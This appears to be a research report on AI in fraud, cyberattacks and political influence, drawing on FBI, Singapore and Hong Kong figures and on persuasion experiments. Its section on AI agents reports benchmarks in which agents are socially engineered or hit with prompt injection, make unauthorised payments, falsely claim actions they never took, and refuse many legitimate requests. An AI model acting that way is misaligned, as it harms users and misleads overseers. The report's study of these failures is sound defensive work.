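The attackers took over the Telegram account of an executive at a cryptocurrency company and used it to message the victim. After some friendly conversation, they sent a link for booking a 30-minute meeting. The meeting took place on a copy of Zoom that they controlled, where the victim saw what looked like the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company. The sound seemed to fail, the page offered troubleshooting steps, and one of them installed the attackers' software.

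The intruders put seven malicious programs on that one computer. The programs copied saved passwords, browser data, Telegram data and notes. They also installed a browser extension, disguised as a tool for editing Google documents offline, that could record keystrokes. Inman and Hernandez believe the intruders wanted the data to steal cryptocurrency and to deceive more people in the victim's name. The hijacked account that began this attack may have come from an earlier theft of that kind.

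The victim thought the video was a deepfake. Mandiant could not recover evidence to confirm this, although it knows the group uses AI tools to edit images and videos for its deceptions. Either way, the video only had to keep the victim in the meeting until the sound failed, which gave the fake executive an excuse not to answer questions.

### The Axios break-in

In March 2026, attackers used much the same method to reach far more computers through Axios, free code that programmers build into websites and apps. Axios is downloaded roughly 100 million times a week, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. In a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) reproduces the account of Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman.

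About two weeks before the break-in, attackers posing as the founder of a company approached Saayman. They had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a Slack workspace with channels of LinkedIn posts and profiles of supposed staff and other software maintainers. They then held a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to attend. A message said something on his computer was out of date, so he installed the missing item, which was a remote-access trojan.

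The trojan gave the attackers his login for npm, the public library from which programmers download Axios. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March they published a version containing malware, and another about 40 minutes later. When users posted warnings, the attackers used his account to delete them. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* explains that a fellow maintainer spotted the problem but could not shut out the stolen account because it had more rights. The fellow maintainer contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

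In those three hours, the attack reached organisations the attackers had never contacted. The attackers did not need to deceive anyone there, because the organisations' computers downloaded the malicious version from the usual source. Trend Micro saw signs of the attack in government, finance, healthcare and other sectors.

The Hacker News' *UNC1069 Social Engineering of Axios* (2026) links the attack to the same North Korean group, and Saayman noticed the resemblance himself. His account does not establish that the attackers used AI. The founder's "likeness" could have been a deepfake or photographs from a public profile, and a few people could have built the Slack workspace by hand.

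### Intruders on the payroll

North Korean groups also get inside companies by applying for jobs there. An applicant deceives the recruiter with a false identity and is hired for a remote technical job, and the employer then supplies the account and password.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how such groups use AI to research particular job markets and roles so that an invented applicant fits the vacancy. They also use it to create social media personas and write CVs, professional emails and developer portfolios, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns AI Is Accelerating Phishing, Malware, and Identity Fraud*. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* (2026) quotes Microsoft as calling the result "sustained, large-scale misuse of legitimate access".

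This kind of intruder is hard to detect because he doesn't need to steal a password or install a trojan, and all his logins are valid. AI helps him meet two long-standing requirements for getting hired, fluent English and a believable work history. These accounts do not show how many employers would have rejected the applicants if they had not used AI.

### Where attackers use AI

Attackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). When researching targets, they have asked models to map who reports to whom in the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies. One attacker tried to find out the exact model of computer that a valuable target used, and asked for photographs of the target using it.

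Attackers use models to write their first messages to targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that drafted phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. The users' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. They typically asked for a short, polite email written as if from an academic or conference organiser, then adjusted the tone and regional vocabulary, but they left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also looked into using another model, DeepSeek, to find targets and write to them automatically, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

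Some attackers also use AI after breaking in. Google describes an Android program that sends the layout of the victim's screen to a Gemini model and carries out the taps and swipes the model outputs. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had sought AI help with 15 different techniques, and some had sought it with 40 or 50.

### Speed, volume and new abilities

In the same October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers "novel offensive capabilities". The Chinese-language users, for example, mainly became more efficient at work they already did. But OpenAI could not see what attackers did outside its services, and it has an interest in showing that its product does little harm.

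Verizon's figures support the claim for the period they cover. Most of the malware that attackers developed with AI used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing programs that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of cases involved techniques with at most one known example.

Later evidence is harder to reconcile with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported malicious programs that use AI to change their own behaviour while running. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The attack code contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the criminals from using the attack widely.

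The claim that AI adds no new ability is therefore out of date for attacks on software, but it still applies to deceiving people. Human fraudsters could pose as a founder, stage a meeting or invent a job applicant without AI, though a group with no Japanese speaker does gain an ability when a model writes its Japanese emails.

The two kinds of attack can also reinforce each other. The flaw Google found let an attacker skip the second step of a login, but only if he already had a valid password. A working attack on such a flaw makes phished passwords more useful.

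### When the victim is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that can operate other software, for example to shop, book travel or pay bills for its user. If the agent has access to the user's money or passwords, an attacker can try to deceive it instead of the person.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines social engineering of an agent by what the attacker may do. The attacker talks to the agent over several turns through outside channels such as messages, using some knowledge of the agent's user, and tries to get the agent to lose money or reveal sensitive information. The attacker cannot change the agent's instructions or plant text in the results its tools return.

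The second restriction separates social engineering from prompt injection, in which an attacker puts commands into material that the agent reads. Suppose Hanne's firm has an agent that pays its invoices. An attacker could send a message falsely saying that the Polish supplier has changed banks, which gives the agent a false reason to do its ordinary job. He could instead hide text in an invoice that orders the agent to pay a different account, which exploits the agent's difficulty in telling data from commands. A filter that removes hidden commands would stop the second attack but not the first. Boots (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that one message can do both, for instance by falsely claiming that the user has approved an action and ordering the agent to proceed.

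### The SEA benchmark

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested 11 models as agents in a simulated world of more than 30 apps, including payment, shopping and work software. They wrote 320 attacks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. GPT-5.4 played the attacker. A typical attack began with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and worked up to a large one, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery.

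The attacks had four levels of difficulty. At the first two, the attacker knew little about the user, and the agent could check the attacker's story with people who would truthfully deny it. At the third, the attacker knew a great deal about the user, and the agent could not reach anyone. At the fourth, accomplices answered the agent's questions and confirmed the lie.

The table shows results for six of the models on the Chinese tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked login details.

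| Model | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with injected commands added | Suspicious claims the agent checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% |

GPT-6 leads GPT-5.4 by two conversations across the 160 Chinese tasks. The ranking also depends on the language. In English, attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 38.8% of the time against Gemini 3.1. The researchers did not test GPT-6 in English.

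Injected commands made most models more vulnerable, but they seem to have made Claude Opus 4.6 more cautious. Across the 11 models, attack success rates with and without injected commands have a correlation of about 0.65, so He et al. go too far in concluding that resisting social engineering and resisting technical attacks are independent skills. Some of the correlation, however, is because both conditions include the same social engineering.

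Agents often failed in ways people do. They agreed to a trivial payment and then judged each larger request separately, without adding up the total. Some followed a link to a phishing page, fetched the user's password from the password manager and typed it in.

Attacks succeeded much more often from the third level on, which He and colleagues attribute to the agent's inability to check the story. But the attacker also knew far more about the user at that level. Since most agents checked few claims even when they could, this extra knowledge may explain much of the rise.

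An agent that resists most attacks may still have poor judgement. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests from real contacts. A safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks on it to 0.6%, but raised its refusal rate for legitimate requests to 55%. Agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 of these false claims across the 160 Chinese tasks.

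Training produced a better balance between blocking attacks and accepting legitimate requests. The researchers used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for checking claims and penalising it for dangerous actions such as transferring money. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5% of legitimate requests.

The benchmark also provides some evidence that AI plans fraud less effectively than humans do. When He and colleagues had three models design the attacks, the best set succeeded against Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human-designed attacks. The models planned to ask for unrealistic sums without building up to them, and they invented facts about the user. The humans had specialist advice and spent about an hour on each attack, while the models received only a subject area and a difficulty level, so better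 instructions might narrow the gap.

Nobody ran the same attacks on people, so the results do not show whether an agent is easier to deceive than its user.

### Deceptive web pages

An AI agent can also encounter deception while browsing the web. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (January 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues tested five programs that let a model use a web browser, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They built 500 tasks, such as completing a survey or shopping online, and added to each page a deceptive pop-up or form field designed to get the agent to grant permissions, download files, or disclose personal or financial details.

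The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, with little difference between the five programs. Requests that looked like the next step of the task worked best (76.0%), closely followed by those that seemed to come from a trusted organisation or person (75.8%). Appeals to urgency, which are common in phishing emails to people, worked least well (62.6%). The agents carried out the requested action in more than half of cases even when it contradicted the user's instructions.

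Persuasion explains only part of this danger, much of which comes from agents filling in whatever a form asks for. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues added a request for extra information to the end of a course registration form. When they described the step as necessary to complete the registration, 78.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 55.0% when they gave no such explanation.

The researchers also tried their most effective attacks on copies of pages from 26 real websites. The success rate was about 12% lower, mainly because the agents struggled with the more complicated pages, not because they recognised more of the attacks.

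The deceiver can also be another AI agent. In October 2026, Boots tested whether Cialdini's principle of consistency works on Qwen3-4B, a very small model. The model first agreed to help with a limited task, such as checking a document. Another agent then asked it to do something its user had not authorised, such as releasing the document. The model attempted the unauthorised action in 43.3% of cases. When the other agent also reminded it of the earlier agreement, it did so in 96.7% of cases, although it still judged the evidence correctly. A separate permission check could still stop the action because it relied on what the user had authorised, not what the other agent said.

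## Economic security: what the losses show

Fraud costs Americans far more than other online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses for 2025 at $20.9 billion and attributes almost 85% of them to fraud. In its first separate count of AI-related complaints, the FBI found 22,364, about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received. They reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

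| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
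| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud makes up about 70% of the AI-related losses. Romance-baiting scams are probably mostly counted as investment fraud, because they end in a fake investment and the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. The losses from business email compromise come from 135 complaints, so one more loss the size of Arup's $25.6 million would have nearly doubled the total for that category.

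The breakdown by type accounts for only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million unassigned. Even if all the unassigned money belonged to investment fraud, the AI-related share of investment fraud losses would rise only to 8.4%.

### What the AI label counts

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it refers to AI. This covers victims who heard a cloned voice, but also victims who put money into a fake AI trading program, where the promise of AI attracted them but the fraudster may not have used any. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it had taken action against companies for false claims about how much money their AI products could make.

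The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints, compared with $21,000 in all complaints. Much of the gap arises because investment fraud, which costs each victim more, makes up a larger share of AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are proportionally closer, at $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. AI may help fraudsters take more from each victim, but people who lose more may also write fuller complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

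Older people do not seem to bear a much larger share of losses from AI-related fraud than of losses overall. Complainants aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

The count could easily be too low, because a victim who has exchanged messages with a stranger for two months can't tell who or what wrote them. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, and points to the gap between the $632 million in investment fraud losses reported as involving AI and the total of more than $8 billion. The FBI is probably right about the victims, but the gap would be the same if none of the other scams had used AI.

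The scam compounds provide better evidence of hidden AI use. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT at work. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If those insiders are typical, the scams behind much of that loss involved AI, though often only for translation.

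A fraud can use AI without AI causing the whole loss. Suppose a syndicate takes $100 million a year without AI, and using a chatbot in every conversation raises that to $110 million. AI then plays a part in all $110 million of losses but causes only $10 million. If victims who account for 5% of the $110 million mention AI when they complain, the official figure is $5.5 million. The FBI's published figures resemble only this last amount.

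News reports often blur the difference. iTnews described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, although the FBI was counting references in complaints. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for losses in which AI played some part, if most complainants were right about its involvement, but the losses that AI caused could be much smaller.

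The FBI has no comparable figure for earlier years, so the count cannot yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million, and all of it was new in 2025, that would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Any larger effect would have to come from AI use that victims did not notice or mention.

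### Operation False Witness

People who have just lost money to fraud are promising targets for another scam, because they have shown they can pay and badly want their money back. In February 2026 OpenAI described a network it called False Witness, which used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers who recover stolen funds and very likely operated from Cambodia.

The scammers promoted at least six fake law firms through social media accounts and online advertisements. They took the lawyers' profile pictures from social media or generated them with AI, and sometimes used the same "attorney" at several firms. One website imitated the site of the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, and sent visitors who clicked to file a complaint to an impostor's Telegram account.

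The supposed lawyers said they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. But they then told some victims to pay a 15% "service fee" before they could receive their recovered funds, and told others to pay for a consultation or make a deposit to activate an account.

The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make fake bar association cards and to write confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere. Their messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

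The case shows how official figures can miss the use of AI. A victim would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had translated the lawyer's messages, so a complaint would probably not have mentioned it. Someone who filed a complaint on the fake IC3 site might also never have filed a real one, believing that the FBI already knew about the fraud.

The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. That sum may include what people lost in the original fraud, so it could overstate how much the recovery scammers took.

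### Falling losses in Singapore and Hong Kong

Scam losses have fallen in Singapore, even though fraudsters who target it can use the same AI models as those who target Americans. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that losses fell by 17.9% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, and cases by 27.6%. The *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that losses fell another 17.9% in the first half of 2026, compared with the same period in 2025.

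Some of the steepest falls were in frauds where AI ought to help scammers most. Cases that began with a phone call fell by 49%. Cases in which a caller pretended to be a friend fell from 1,052 to 353, and phishing losses fell from S$30 million to S$9.6 million.

Losses from business email compromise, by contrast, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million, and cases rose from 156 to 262. The Singapore Police Force lists "digital manipulation" among the methods, alongside spoofed and hijacked email accounts, but does not attribute the rise to AI. A few very large frauds could explain much of the increase in losses, but not the increase in cases.

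Hong Kong's figures show how easily AI can be blamed for a rise in losses. In September 2025, police announced that losses from technology crime had risen 18% to HK$3.6 billion in the first seven months of the year. Kong, in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*, linked the increase to criminals using AI to find richer targets. A police superintendent told the public broadcaster RTHK (2025) that offenders could easily use AI or deepfakes and that police had found traces of AI in quite a lot of ransomware cases.

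Losses then fell, and in the first five months of 2026 they were 17.1% lower than a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a paper by government officials. Criminals are very unlikely to have given up AI in the meantime, so something else must have outweighed whatever AI contributed. Losses from deception of all kinds had already fallen by 11.3% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, a page by the police's anti-fraud centre (ADCC).

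The police recorded 11,565 technology crimes in early 2026, none of them deepfake scams. They can record such a scam only if somebody recognises the fake, and an email written by AI does not count as a deepfake. Phishing was one of the few crimes to increase, with 1,009 cases in five months compared with 1,093 in the whole of 2025.

Losses might have fallen further without AI, so these declines do not prove that it is harmless. Both governments have worked hard against scams, and syndicates may have moved to victims elsewhere, which translation software makes easier. Tabla's *Senior Minister Shanmugam Warns Internet-enabled Scams and AI Pose Challenges* reports that Singapore's home affairs minister still warned of the powerful threat from AI in August 2026. But reported losses rose by 26% in the United States in 2025 while they fell in Singapore and Hong Kong, which suggests that local conditions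 have so far affected the totals more than AI has.

### Estimates and forecasts

Most victims never complain to the authorities, so several organisations have tried to estimate the true losses. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Consumers reported losing just over $12 billion to fraud in 2024, and the FTC estimates that the true losses could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Reported losses rose to $15.9 billion in 2025. Adding this figure to the FBI's total would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3.

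The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is the FBI's $893 million in reported losses multiplied by 7.1, the factor the group's report, *The Scam Economy*, uses to allow for underreporting. The estimate therefore has the same uncertainty about what AI did as the FBI's count. The press release says that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but that amount is already part of the $148 billion because the FBI's total includes the AI-related complaints.

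Multiplying all reported losses by the same number to account for unreported ones can greatly overstate the total if people with large losses are more likely to report them. Suppose 1,000 people lose $100 each and one person loses $100,000, for a true total of $200,000. If 5% of the people who lost $100 report it, along with the person who lost $100,000, reported losses come to $105,000. Multiplying by 20, because about one victim in 20 reported, gives $2.1 million, more than ten times the true total.

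The FTC's estimates of scam losses among people aged 60 and over depend heavily on the method. People in this age group reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that their true losses were between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure cannot be a measure of AI fraud, because it is almost as large as the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded that year for internet crime of every kind. Even so, people often repeat the $40 billion as a forecast of AI fraud.

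Total losses reported to the FBI have since grown by about 29% a year. At that pace they would reach roughly $35 billion in 2027, whatever part AI played, so losses close to Deloitte's figure would not show that AI caused the growth.

### Verification, trust and market hoaxes

Figures for stolen money would leave out some of the economic harm that security researchers expect from AI, such as the cost of checking who is really calling or writing. In Singapore, major banks now send customers a notification in the banking app when calling them, so that customers can tell the call is genuine. Banks there also stopped letting retail customers use nicknames in the PayNow payment service, because scammers used them to pose as other people or organisations. These measures cost money to build and make payments slightly less convenient, but banks introduced them to counter scams in general, so they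 do not show how much AI has added to the cost.

The time spent on checks also depends on what a firm decides to check. If Hanne, the clerk at the furniture importer, spent five minutes calling the supplier about each of 2,000 invoices a year, she would need 167 hours. If she called only when a supplier changed its bank details, say 40 times a year, she would need a little over three hours.

A second claim is that people will stop trusting anyone they can't meet. Listeners in the voice-clone experiments mistook about a third of real voices for AI, so honest callers may well face more suspicion. Fraud statistics cannot measure this damage, because people don't report deals they avoided out of suspicion.

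The losses show that many people still trust strangers online. Online shopping scams in Singapore rose by 19% in the first half of 2026. Cases involving Pokémon cards more than doubled, largely because buyers paid strangers for cards that were supposed to arrive months later.

Hoaxes have moved financial markets, but only briefly in the best-known cases. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The index fell about 1%, wiping out about $136 billion in value, and again recovered within minutes.

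The older hoax was a single sentence and used no AI, yet it had the larger effect, perhaps because it came from a trusted account. Such hoaxes can do harm even when the market recovers quickly, since someone who knew about one in advance could profit from a three-minute dip. But these two cases are not evidence that AI can cause lasting damage to a market.

Losses are better documented when investors are deceived one at a time. The FBI received about 1,600 complaints in 2025 about fake investment clubs, with losses of $160 million. Some clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives to recommend an investment, though the FBI does not say how much of the money was lost to those clubs. Fake endorsements do not always lead to reported losses. According to the Hong Kong Government, by the end of May 2024 the police there knew of 21 deepfake videos that impersonated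 officials or celebrities, and had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

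## Political security: voters, officials and public trust

Fraudsters imitate politicians to make money, but people with political aims can use the same tools. A campaign might use AI to win over voters, a spy to get close to an official, and a government to run an influence operation, which is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. For instance, a campaign has to persuade thousands of voters, while a spy may need to fool only one official.

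### Persuading voters

Most of the typed debates in which AI beat skilled humans were about policy. In a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could also change people's choice of candidate. In the main experiment, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

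*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. David Rand, a senior author of the underlying study, told *Scientific American* that the effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

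The effects were larger outside the presidential race. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes many cases in which opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more. The average shift on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also reached double digits. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

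A shift on the scale does not always change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 25 still prefers the other candidate. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* cites Rand's estimate that roughly one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote.

Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of advertisements that other researchers had tested on other people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a more direct comparison in the first of its two experiments, which had 19,145 participants in total. Some people talked to one of four models about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, and others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds on the same question. The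 models raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

The models moved people by 13.6 points on the minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The models' effect was larger than either figure, but this comparison is weaker than the one on immigration.

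The models also had more of each person's attention. In a typical conversation the AI wrote 614 words, while a speaker in a one-minute video says perhaps 150. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation persuades better than a short advertisement, but not that AI is more persuasive per minute.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments with 10,417 people that two earlier models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were only about as persuasive as human videos. Those models typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, so later models may be more persuasive partly because they write more, as in the debates. But supplying more facts may not fully explain the improvement. In the 2026 paper, telling models to rely on information made no measurable difference overall, and it reduced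 GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### Getting voters to listen

All these experiments paid people for their attention. A campaign can show an advertisement to people watching a football match, but it can't make them chat with a model. Suppose that in a state with a million voters, 300,000 see the immigration video and 10,000 agree to talk to a model about immigration. At the rates above, the video would persuade 40,500 people and the model about 2,000.

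In their 2025 paper, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by conventional methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. They still concluded that chatbots posed little threat of mass persuasion at the time, because conventional campaigning was much easier to expand.

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience it could try to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such a company could change users' political views. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only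 when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a barely detectable amount. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the secret campaign shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open argument shifted them by about 21.

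The chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, yet the subject came up in an average of only 3.0 conversations per person when the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 when it argued against it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

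Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. If the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it averaged 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations among them, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open argument. A passing remark evidently has a much weaker effect than a conversation about the subject. Timing also favored the open argument, because the researchers measured its effect immediately.

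The result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly convert its users while helping them plan holidays. It is less reassuring when a company has hundreds of millions of users, because even a one-point shift, if real, could decide a close vote. A company could also try to persuade users openly, though Velez and colleagues point out that this would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

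Few Americans seem to have asked chatbots for political advice before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. It also cites research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people asked chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

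AI summaries in search results reach more people because nobody has to seek them out. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details from such a summary. The experiments tested conversations, which are much longer than a summary, so their results do not show how persuasive a summary would be.

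### Posing as officials and approaching them

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted to arranging the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A jury acquitted him in 2025 of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate.

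The call needed only a short recording in a familiar voice, and listeners had no way to ask it questions. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. The call may still have reduced turnout, but nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of it. A human impressionist could have recorded the same message, so AI mainly made it cheaper and easier to produce.

In mid-2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account in his name on the messaging app Signal. The impersonator contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. In a cable that the *Washington Post* reported in July 2025, the State Department warned that the impersonator was using AI-generated voice and text, probably to gain access to information or accounts. An American official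 told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

Voicemail suits an impersonator because the target cannot interrupt, which is also why a recorded video suited the fraudsters at Arup. An impersonator can clone a secretary of state's voice from hours of public recordings, and a foreign minister has a professional reason to reply to a message from the secretary. The attempt could have succeeded with a single reply, so its failure with five people is weak evidence about how often the method works.

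An intelligence service can also approach officials under an invented identity. In February 2026, OpenAI described a case it named Silver Lining Playbook, in which a small group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, posed as staff of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They drafted emails offering well-paid, confidential advisory work to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance.

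The emails flattered each target about their experience in government, stayed vague about the work and tried to move the conversation to a video call. The users uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of one target, an American in Shanghai, and asked for a message based on it. One user also asked how to install software for swapping faces in live video. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails and saw no sign that anyone had replied.

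Security agencies in several countries had already warned of recruiters who pose as consultants, so the method does not depend on AI. ChatGPT supplied fluent English and personal detail, as it does for ordinary phishing. But a recruiter needs an official to keep talking and eventually disclose information, so a click alone is of little use. The romance-baiting trial, in which an AI won more trust than a human did over a week, is closer to this task than any phishing test, although its volunteers had no secrets to protect.

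### Covert influence operations

The same OpenAI report describes a much larger Chinese effort. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The status reports suggested that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used Chinese models running on its own computers. They mentioned more than 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forging documents, and posing as American officials to intimidate critics.

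In October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI found matching posts online, but hardly anyone had seen them. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular picture on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user's report, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

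Most of what is known about the size of the effort comes from one person's reports, and staff have reason to exaggerate to their superiors. Still, OpenAI matched several claims to public evidence. One report described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and such material did circulate in 2023.

View counts are a poor measure of whether that kind of operation worked. A false obituary can frighten its subject and his family even if only a few hundred people see it. The operators' failure to turn the Japanese public against a politician therefore doesn't show that they failed to silence dissidents.

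A Russian case in the same report gives the clearest evidence that a post's audience depends on the following of the account that publishes it. Users linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel, generated seven posts with a single ChatGPT request. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

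The comparison covers only six posts, but they came from one batch and one model, so differences in the writing are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 times. An operator who wants readers needs popular accounts, which a language model cannot create just by generating text. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made the same point about distribution in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024).

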